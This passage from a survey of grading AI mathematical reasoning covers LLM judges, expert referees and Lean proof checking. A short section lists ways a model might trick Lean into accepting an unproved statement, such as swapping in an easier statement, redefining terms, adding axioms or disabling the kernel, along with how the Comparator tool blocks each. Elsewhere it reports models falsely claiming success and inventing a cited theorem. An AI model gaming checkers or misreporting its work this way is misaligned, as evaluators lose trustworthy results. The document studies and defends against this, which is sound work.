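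A comparison group of 195 American adults accepted about 25% of the flawed solutions, more than Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The adults graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones. The adults were about six points better at solving problems than at catching these flaws, while GPT-5 was over 40 points better. Strong models can evidently be much better at finding answers than at evaluating arguments.

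To test whether correct answers led models to accept flawed reasoning, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and increased each answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected 51% to 87% of the solutions. Next, without changing the text, the team replaced only the model's internal representation of the answer with one from the altered version, which reversed 52% to 86% of the verdicts. The models had therefore accepted the reasoning partly because the answer was correct. A careful grader would also reject a solution with a wrong answer, so the rejections are less telling than the models' earlier failure to catch the same flaws when the answer was right.

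Process reward models also missed more flawed solutions when the final answer was correct. One from the Qwen team, with 7 billion parameters, caught 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with correct answers.

### Detecting an error and locating it

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) asked judges specifically to look for a bad step. They took 450 solutions in which human labelers had approved every step and had a language model rewrite one middle step so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. The judges read the whole solution and had to name the faulty step or report that there was none.

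| Judge | Reported an error in flawed solutions | Named the right step | Reported an error in sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Judges that were looking for an error also reported one in about half of the sound solutions (last column), which explains much of the apparent contradiction between these detection rates and the audit of CoT-Pass@k. A benchmark that used GPT-4.1 this way would reject most of a perfect solver's work. The solutions tested were also much shorter than those in the audit, with a median of 13 steps, and the planted errors were designed to break the logic instead of changing a single number.

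The judges did better when they evaluated one step at a time, given the steps before it. They caught 83% to 95% of the rewritten steps, and o4-mini wrongly flagged only 10% of the originals. But at that rate, if the errors were independent, a grader that rejected any solution with a flagged step would reject about three quarters of sound 13-step solutions.

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps at random and had the judges rate how complete each solution was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when shown which steps were missing. These reference ratings come from a model, not people, so the size of the overestimate is uncertain. But the result fits the cyclist example and the gap-filling that Naik and colleagues observed with proofs. A capable model can fill in a missing step so easily that it may not detect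 the gap.

### Fluent reasoning can also sell a wrong answer

The reasoning also influences how model graders judge the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether an answer was correct, with and without showing them the reasoning behind it. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Answers accepted without the reasoning | Answers accepted with the reasoning |
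|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

Reading the reasoning made weaker judges more likely to accept an answer and stronger judges less likely to. But the stronger judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which writes more plausible arguments. This suggests that a benchmark's judge can become less reliable as the models it grades improve.

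Tu and colleagues then added true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. When these came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. When they came at the end, it fell only to 39.2%. The judge was reacting to how well the text read as well as to what it established. All the judges had to give a verdict immediately, and they might have been less affected if allowed to reason first.

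### Do marking schemes and other aids help?

The best evidence that judges can find real flaws comes from proofs. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read proofs from withdrawn machine learning papers and rated from 0 to 10 how much work each would take to repair. It gave 5 or more to 12 of 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw, and to 2 of 13 that reviewers had described as correct. The prompt asks for every imperfection but bases the rating on the consequences, so the judge can report a slip without failing the proof. The highest ratings require the judge to show that the claim is false. But the sample is small, and a proof has no final answer that could mislead the judge.

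Ospanov and colleagues found on Trojan-Bench that a marking scheme and reference solution for each problem can also help, but mainly for stronger judges. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), models gave physics solutions too many marks even with a marking scheme, and without one most barely distinguished good work from bad.

A judge can also find an error and still give too much credit. Gonzalez and colleagues describe judges that identified a fatal algebraic error in a university-level proof but awarded generous partial credit. A marking scheme that fixes the penalty for each kind of error should help, but not when the judge misses the error. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the scheme included a worked example of shuffled steps, yet many judges still gave full marks to solutions with shuffled steps.

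Some apparent successes do not show whether graders check the steps. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a list of common errors helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify bad reasoning. But the paper defined bad reasoning as reasoning that led to a wrong answer, so a judge could do well on the test by checking answers.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four model judges found faulty steps better when given the correct answer, which could let them concentrate on the steps instead of solving the problem. On 600 solutions from PRMBench, knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

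### Two checks for any judged metric

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks before anyone treats a judged metric as evidence about reasoning:

- **Publish how the judge responds to planted errors.** The test solutions should have corrupted reasoning and correct answers. If the judge accepts them as often as unaltered solutions, its approval provides no evidence that the reasoning is free of such errors.
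- **Report the metric beside the version without a judge.** This means giving Pass@k next to CoT-Pass@k, at more than one token limit, and both with and without thinking before the answer. The difference is everything that the judge contributes.

The checks work best together, because a small difference between the two scores could mean either that the reasoning is sound or that the judge misses its flaws. They also need only modest compute. The whole planted-error test used about a sixth as many judge tokens as Qwen3.6 used on the comparison of solvers. The planted errors should vary in size, since a judge may reasonably pass a solution with a slip but not one with a circular argument. The test also needs unaltered solutions to reveal false alarms like those in C2-Faith.

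The results also show whether a benchmark can correct for its judge's mistakes. The correction in the previous section divides by r − f, the difference between the shares of sound and flawed solutions that the judge accepts. For V4-Flash and a wrong number in the middle, both shares are 93%, so the difference is zero and no correction is possible. For Claude Fable 5 and the flaws that Sun and colleagues planted, the difference is at least 74 points, which is large enough. But the correction would be accurate only if the judge caught the flaws that models produce naturally as often as it caught the planted ones, and people would have to grade a sample of real solutions to find that out.

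## Grading by human experts

Researchers measure automatic graders against human grades, but human graders also make mistakes, and their work is slow and expensive.

### A grading protocol, from recruiting to reconciling

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges grade 5,062 model-written proofs for 1,010 competition problems in four weeks. All the judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it. One of them coordinated the work, answering questions and looking into disagreements.

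Judges labeled each proof correct or incorrect and explained why. They used general guidelines rather than a marking scheme for each problem. The guidelines covered how many omissions and slips a correct proof could contain, and were meant to prevent overly strict grading. Four experienced judges first tested the process on about 300 proofs, with two people grading about 35% of them. The team then clarified the instructions.

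The grading page showed the problem, a reference solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. They could also abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. If convoluted proofs were more likely to go ungraded, the corpus would contain too few of the proofs that people find hardest to judge.

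After several hundred proofs, the team began showing judges a list of possible errors written by o4-mini, without its verdict. The judges reported that the list made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the team compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, and the coordinator reviewed their disagreements. Some arose from unclear instructions, which the team could fix. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and better instructions cannot prevent that.

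Double-checking takes less work when one grader reviews another's decisions instead of grading the same answers independently. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a 2025 university competition where two graders each took five problems and then reviewed the other's five. This can catch mistakes, but it measures agreement less reliably because the reviewer already knows the first grade.

### How often an expert is wrong

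The two judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. Suppose each judge is wrong with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This simplifies to 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, and the smaller solution is p = (1 − √0.808) / 2, or about 5%. The larger solution, 95%, would mean the judges were nearly always wrong. Judges marked 43% of the corpus as correct. If that share also holds for the double-graded proofs, kappa is about 0.80.

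The true error rate is probably higher than 5%, because the formula assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. When both judges miss a well-hidden flaw, their agreement lowers the estimated error rate even though both are wrong. If this happened on 3% of proofs, 90.4% overall agreement would imply an error rate of about 5.2% per judge on the remaining proofs. Including the shared mistakes, each judge would be wrong on about 8% of all proofs. Shared mistakes are plausible here, since both judges could rely on the same reference solution and, for most of the project, the same list of possible problems from o4-mini.

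The 5% figure also combines two kinds of mistake: passing flawed proofs and failing sound ones. The first kind was probably more common, since most disagreements came from overlooked errors. In the extreme case where the judges never failed a sound proof, the same level of disagreement would mean each judge missed about 8% of flawed proofs. About one in eight proofs labeled correct would then be flawed, even though only 5% of all labels were wrong.

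Experts who agree that a solution is flawed may still disagree about where it first goes wrong, as the ProcessBench annotators often did.

### The USA Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 and 2026

Expert grading drew attention to the weakness of models' proofs in March 2025. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted all six problems four times. The USAMO does not publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the team wrote a 7-point scheme for each problem, based on solutions from an online forum that the graders had checked for correctness. Four experts practiced on three problems from 2024, and each solution was then graded independently by two of them.

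The first six models all scored below 5%. By then, leading models were matching top human contestants on the AIME, which is graded only on final answers. The team later added five more models, whose solutions were not fully anonymous to the graders. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Score out of 42 | Percentage | Cost of all 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 30% | $0.91 |
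| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% | $6.23 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% | $24.17 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% | $2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original version) | 2.0 | 5% | $2.03 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 3% | $228.15 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2% | $1.11 |

USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, and students qualify for the USAMO partly through the AIME. The difference between scores on the two therefore reflects difficulty as well as any gap between correct answers and correct reasoning. The Open Proof Corpus gives a fairer comparison because it grades both answers and reasoning on the same problems.

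The graders also recorded where each solution first went wrong. Flawed logic was the most common error, and models frequently dismissed a critical step as trivial. Some errors seemed to come from training on final answers. For example, QwQ correctly worked out on one problem that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, but put only "2" in its final box. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

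A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. Over four attempts at each problem, it lost 3 of 168 points. The MathArena team used models to do the first round of grading:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. People then rewrote large parts of most of the drafts, some of which excluded minor variations on a valid approach.
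2. Gemini rewrote each proof in a standard style without changing the mathematics, to reduce the influence of presentation.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the proof separately and could run code to check calculations. If their scores were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. (The team now recommends a one-point limit.) Otherwise, each model read all three evaluations and graded again, and the lowest new score counted.
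4. People reviewed every solution with the help of the models' explanations.

The table shows the scores of three models after human review, alongside the scores from the jury and from each of its members.

| Source of the score | GPT-5.4's proofs | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
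| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

For each model, the jury's total is within one point of the reviewed total, out of a possible 168. In 2025, by contrast, o3-mini graded its own solutions at 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9.

The reviewers read the jury's explanations, so they were not independent of it. Many solutions to the two geometry problems contained pages of algebra, so the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant issue and mainly checked that it penalized these issues consistently. The human review therefore could not catch errors that all three jury models had missed on these problems, which make up a third of the exam. The main result still holds, because GPT-5.5 would have at least 109 of 168 points (65%) even with no points for geometry.

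### Submitting proofs to official graders

The MathArena team also arranged for the official graders of two university competitions to mark models' proofs. This avoids recruiting graders or writing marking schemes and allows a direct comparison with human contestants.

The organizers of the 2025 Putnam competition accepted six sets of AI-written solutions to its 12 problems. Putnam graders mark all the human entries once and then re-mark the best ones. They marked the AI entries only in this second round, with the same marking schemes. They knew that AI had written these entries but not which model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, running in a system that repeatedly checks and revises its proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

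The Miklós Schweitzer competition, for advanced students in Hungary, accepted one set of solutions to its ten problems from a language model. Human contestants also submit their work as PDFs, so the organizers could add the model's entry without telling the graders that AI had written it. This keeps that knowledge from making graders harsher or more lenient, although they might still guess from the style.

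### First Proof and research mathematics

Competition graders know that each problem has a fairly short solution, and they usually have one to compare against. Research proofs are harder to grade because few people may know the field and a proof can depend on results from many other papers. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tested models on research problems three times in 2026, each time using ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published.

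In February, the organizers released the first batch of questions to the public for a week and did not grade the solutions. They wrote in *First Proof* (2026) that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch, in June, for which 30 recruited referees graded 39 solutions from four AI systems. The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three specialists reviewed each solution. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to consider whether another expert could be trusted to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

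The referees found errors that a less specialized reader would probably miss. One solution from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (with possible exceptions on a set of probability zero). That distinction was the main difficulty of the problem. In another solution, the model invented a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a real paper by the problem's author. In general, the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hard ones.

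One weakness of the grading scale was that a correct and comprehensible solution could not receive a grade below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. One solution from ProofCouncil, a system that runs several models together, followed a published paper almost line by line in places without citing it. The solution passed, although the editors remarked that a journal would probably reject such a paper immediately.

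### Borderline grades in the second batch

Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ProofCouncil solved six or seven of the ten problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. Howlett attributed the ranges to answers near the pass mark.

ProofCouncil's score is uncertain partly because it submitted nothing for Problem 6, where OpenAI's interface kept returning errors. The editors passed six of its solutions and thought it plausible that it would have solved Problem 6 too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on every other problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted solutions to all ten problems and passed on five, so the lower figure of four presumably reflects a borderline grade.

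Abouzaid and colleagues describe a clear case of disagreement among referees, although it did not affect the number of passes. ProofCouncil's solution to a problem on matroids (structures that generalize linear independence) relied on a claim for which it cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Since they agreed on where the gap was and disagreed only about how serious it was, better error-finding would not resolve this kind of disagreement, though it would resolve most of those in the Open Proof Corpus.

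Experts also disagree outside mathematics. In BenGER, a benchmark of German law, the average spread between reviewers' scores was 23.9 raw points. A legal question often has more than one defensible answer, so graders can differ even when none of them has overlooked anything.

Leaving out contested cases makes expert grades look more certain than they are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the second batch into a test for automatic graders, but dropped one system's solutions and, of the rest, kept only those on which the referees agreed. A grader could do well on this test and still be unreliable on borderline proofs.

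### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes double-blind reviews with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which the second batch had combined in one grade. The organizers ran five systems from October 2 to 5, 2026, allowing each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty referees then met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University, and the results appeared on October 14.

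In the grading described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), experts gave scores from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Declining a problem scored 0. If a sound proof earns 1 and a worthless one earns −1, a system with probability q of being right has an expected score of 2q − 1 if it submits, so it should decline when q is below one half. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

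| System | Main underlying model | Correct | Not correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The headline scores of 9/10 and 7/10 count only correct solutions, so declining a problem earns no credit. Siege solved three of the five problems it attempted, but it would still have scored 3/10 if it had submitted bad proofs for the five it declined. A reader who cares about wasted checking time would also need the average scores.

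According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. ProofCouncil solved two more problems at about 52 times the cost. Humanize, the only system built on an open-weight model, cost about $2,000, and all its solutions contained major errors.

The separate scores for citations and exposition show weaknesses that the correctness results don't, and these can make even a correct proof a lot of work for the reader. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

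First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This implies that ProofCouncil previously scored seven, presumably including the problem it never submitted. The comparison is rough because both the problems and the scoring rules had changed. For the same reasons, *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate.

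### What expert grading costs

The amount of expert time per solution depends heavily on the difficulty of the mathematics.

| Project | Graders | Solutions | Graders per solution | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof or Bluff?* | 4 | 264 | 2 | 0 to 7 |
| Open Proof Corpus | 13 | 5,062 | 1, or 2 for about 10% | Correct or incorrect |
| First Proof, second batch | 30 | 39 | 2 or 3 | Four grades |
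| First Proof, third batch | 30 | 45 | 2 or 3 | −1 to 1, for three qualities |

In the Open Proof Corpus, the average judge gave about 430 verdicts in four weeks, or roughly 15 a day. First Proof's referees each wrote about two reports a day. If all 30 worked on both days of the October meeting, they spent a total of 60 days on 45 solutions, or about 1.3 days per solution. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to generate and, at that rate, took about 13 days of expert time to grade.

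This does not include the time mathematicians spent contributing problems, writing up their solutions and refereeing each other's work. Once the solutions are public, newer models may have seen them, so the next batch needs new problems. Finding referees can also be difficult. Howlett quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, calling the grading of AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

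First Proof's meetings allowed results to appear within two weeks of testing, whereas journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof. But preparing the third batch took two more months, and developers can release new models in that time. Even during the four weeks of grading for the Open Proof Corpus, DeepSeek released a new version of R1, and the team used it to replace another model.

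### How uncertain is 7 out of 10?

Because grading is expensive, samples are small. Suppose the ten problems are a random sample from a larger set, and a system solves a share p of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses a common approximation for the 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of solutions. For 7 out of 10, this gives 42% to 98%. The approximation is poor for such small samples, and for 9 out of 10 it extends to an impossible 109%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is

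[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 9 out of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 70 out of 100 | 60% to 78% |

A system that scores 7 out of 10 might solve fewer than half of such problems in general, or nearly nine in ten.

Comparing ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra is somewhat easier because they attempted the same problems, but the evidence is still weak. ProofCouncil failed one problem and GPT-6 Astra failed three. If those three include the one ProofCouncil failed, the systems' results differed on two problems, both of which ProofCouncil solved. Two equally good systems would produce a split that lopsided half the time. If GPT-6 Astra solved the problem ProofCouncil failed, the split was three to one in ProofCouncil's favor, which is even less surprising. *Proof or Bluff?* has the same difficulty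 because it uses only six problems. Its results separate the four best models from most of the others but are not enough to rank those four, even though their scores range from 19% to 30%.

These calculations assume that every grade is correct. If each of ten grades had a 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 40% chance of at least one mistake, which could turn a score of 7 into a 6 or an 8. More referees per solution would reduce this risk, but only more problems can narrow the intervals above. At the October rate, grading five systems on 100 problems would take about 670 days of expert time.

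## Proofs checked by computer

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, so no expert has to read them. It grades every step, but the result is a pass or fail as mechanical as exact-match scoring. The solver has more work to do, because it must write the proof in the formal language. Most AI systems that write formal proofs use a proof assistant called Lean.

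### How Lean checks a step

This is a Lean proof that 16/64 + 1/2 = 3/4:

```
theorem total : (16 : ℚ) / 64 + 1 / 2 = 3 / 4 := by
  have h : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
  rw [h]
  norm_num
```

The first line is the statement, and ℚ means that the numbers are fractions. The second line states that 16/64 = 1/4 and proves it with norm_num, a program that does arithmetic. The third line replaces 16/64 with 1/4, and the last line does the remaining sum. norm_num outputs a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it, so nobody has to trust norm_num itself. If the solver had written 1/3 instead of 1/4, Lean would report an error on the second line and reject the proof.

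A solver who wants to justify the second line by cancelling the sixes has to state the general rule. For digits a, b and c, the rule is that (10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c. Lean does not accept an appeal to this rule until someone proves it, and nobody can, because three lines are enough to refute it:

```
theorem no_rule : ¬ ∀ a b c : ℚ, (10*a + b) / (10*b + c) = a / c := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 2 4
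  norm_num at h1
```

The symbols ¬ ∀ mean "it is not true that for all". The proof assumes the rule, applies it to 1, 2 and 4 to get 12/24 = 1/4, and uses norm_num to show that this is false.

With other step graders, even a low error rate adds up over a long solution. The kernel applies fixed rules, so it can check millions of steps without this problem. But it gives no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap fails even if a marking scheme would give it 6 points out of 7.

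### Does the formal statement match the question?

Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ in meaning from the original question. If someone leaves ℚ out of the first example, Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and rounds every division down, so 16/64, 1/2 and 3/4 all equal 0. The theorem then reduces to 0 + 0 = 0, and Lean would accept a proof of it. It would also accept a proof that 16/64 + 1/2 = 1/4.

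Mismatches also occur in research. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, which are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine were formal statements from seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. This doesn't mean that Lean accepted a bad proof. Two of the other problems are still open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant. The wording of the seventh, problem 741, doesn't specify which kind of "density" is meant. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and a third version remains open.

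People therefore have to check the formal statements. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, also called FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 of them. Fifty come from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom, who runs the main online catalog of Erdős problems, reviewed them. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that errors might remain because its staff are not Lean experts, and said it was seeking further review.

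Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, and people need to do it only once per problem. Still, expert review missed many errors in the original FrontierMath, which scored only final answers.

### Submissions that cheat

A model that can run code might try to make Lean accept a statement the model has not proved. FrontierMath Erdős and MathArena's Lean benchmark use Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, to guard against this. Comparator compiles each submission in isolation and compares it with a trusted copy of the statement.

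| Attempted shortcut | How Comparator blocks it |
|---|---|
| Prove a similar but easier statement | Requires a statement identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial | Compares every definition that the statement uses |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a placeholder for the proof | Allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel during compilation | Runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

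Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox that isolates the submission. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has some bugs, but expects false positives to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognize.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. The release includes a Lean version of this proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, about a third of the results had Lean proofs.

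The Lean version is good evidence that the theorem is true, but it does not make the proof readable. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI, and many of its citations irrelevant (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Formal proofs can also be far too long to read. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and the Lean code is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A benchmark that grades exposition, as First Proof does, therefore still needs readers as well as a proof checker.

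A formal proof also does not show how the solver found it. A model could get 1/4 by cancelling the sixes in its reasoning trace, then submit the valid proof above. Lean would also accept the search for six consecutive primes that Ren and colleagues classified as a hack, if the solution proved that the numbers were prime and had the right product. Formal checking rules out unsupported answers, but not methods that a benchmark's designers wanted to exclude.

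### Translating a written proof into Lean

Lean could also be used to grade a proof written in ordinary language if AI translates the proof into Lean first. This became much more practical in 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta claimed in a May paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the work was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code that experts judged successful. By November, Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours.

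A translator can repair a proof while formalizing it, which is a weakness for grading that model judges share. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages, the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, corrected them, and completed the formal proof. A successful translation shows that the theorem is true, and perhaps that the original argument can be repaired. To grade the original text, someone would also need a list of the repairs and a rule for how many points to deduct for each.

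### PutnamBench, then and now

In 2025, models were much better at writing proofs in ordinary language than in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two on PutnamBench, a set of formally stated problems from the Putnam competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems as the best formal prover, Goedel-Prover-V2. Formal provers were usually models trained specifically for Lean, while the strongest general models struggled with it.

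Developers have since found ways to use general models for formal proof. In LEAP, a system from Kung and colleagues (2026), a general model plans the proof informally, splits it into smaller parts, and revises the Lean code using compiler feedback.

According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company's system had solved 500 of 660 PutnamBench problems by the end of November 2025. The company reports that the system had solved all 672 problems in the expanded set by August 25, 2026. The average cost per solved problem rose from $23 to $74, presumably in part because the later figure includes the hardest problems. The most expensive problem cost $1,469.

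Many solutions to past Putnam problems are public, so models may have seen some of them in training, but the 2025 competition provided new problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that its system proved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other 4 over the following days. The 652-line proof for the first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens.

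### Research problems

Scores are much lower on research mathematics. ArXivLean, part of the MathArena platform, consists of 41 theorems from papers that appeared in March and April 2026. A language model wrote the formal statements and a human expert checked them. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved 17% of the theorems (7 of 41), and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 15%.

GPT-5.5 scored 74% on MathArena's final-answer questions from research papers. ArXivLean contains different problems, so the difference in scores does not measure the difficulty of formalization alone. But formalization clearly accounts for a large part of the difference, since a single ArXivLean problem can require thousands of lines of code.

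FrontierMath Erdős is harder still. All 68 of its conjectures were open in August 2026, and Bloom chose them for their difficulty and mathematical interest. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the benchmark can include false conjectures. In contrast, a problem that asks for an example of some object can't be solved if no such object exists.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, for a score of 3%. The other four models (two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable) resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, but this did not count because it cost $405.

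A lead of two problems out of 68 is normally weak evidence that one model is better, but GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems in all eight further attempts, each time for under $300. The other four models had failed all eight of their attempts at them. GPT-6 Astra was evidently better at these two problems, although they were chosen only after it had solved them.

| Project | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
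| PutnamBench, November 2025 | 500 of 660 | $23 per solved problem |
| PutnamBench, August 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 per solved problem |
| Open Erdős statements, May 2026 | 9 of 353 | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | About $10,000 per solved problem |

The last figure includes the failed attempts. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of over $220,000.

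All these costs are for finding and writing proofs. Checking a finished proof takes only computer time. In First Proof, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's solutions cost little to write, but experts took days to grade them.

A model that scores low on these benchmarks may still be able to solve the problems. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that the Lean version had to prove from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite, because the result was missing from Lean's mathematical library. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still run out of money before formalizing it.

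The benchmark is also aging quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Future models may train on these solutions, so fair comparisons will have to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends.

### Lighter checkers

Some benchmarks use simpler logic, so a computer can check solutions without Lean. *LogicGraph* contains 900 puzzles. A program generated them from formal rules, and a language model turned them into stories. To grade a solution, a model translates each step into logical notation. Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, then checks whether the step follows from the premises it cites, and whether the conclusion follows from all the premises used.

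Separating translation from judgment greatly improved agreement with human experts. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the solutions itself, with a reference, it agreed with the experts on 77% of steps and 71% of whole proofs. When it only translated the solutions, without a reference, and Prover9 judged them, agreement was 99% on steps and 95% on proofs. Stronger judges reached 87% agreement on steps and 84% on proofs.

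Prover9 receives only the cited premises, so it cannot silently supply a missing one, as model judges sometimes did on these puzzles. Incomplete premises and invalid deductions were among the most common errors in the solutions.

The translation can still go wrong, since a model could add the missing premise. It works well here partly because every story began as formal logic and the translator is given examples that match formulas to sentences. Ordinary prose would be harder to translate.

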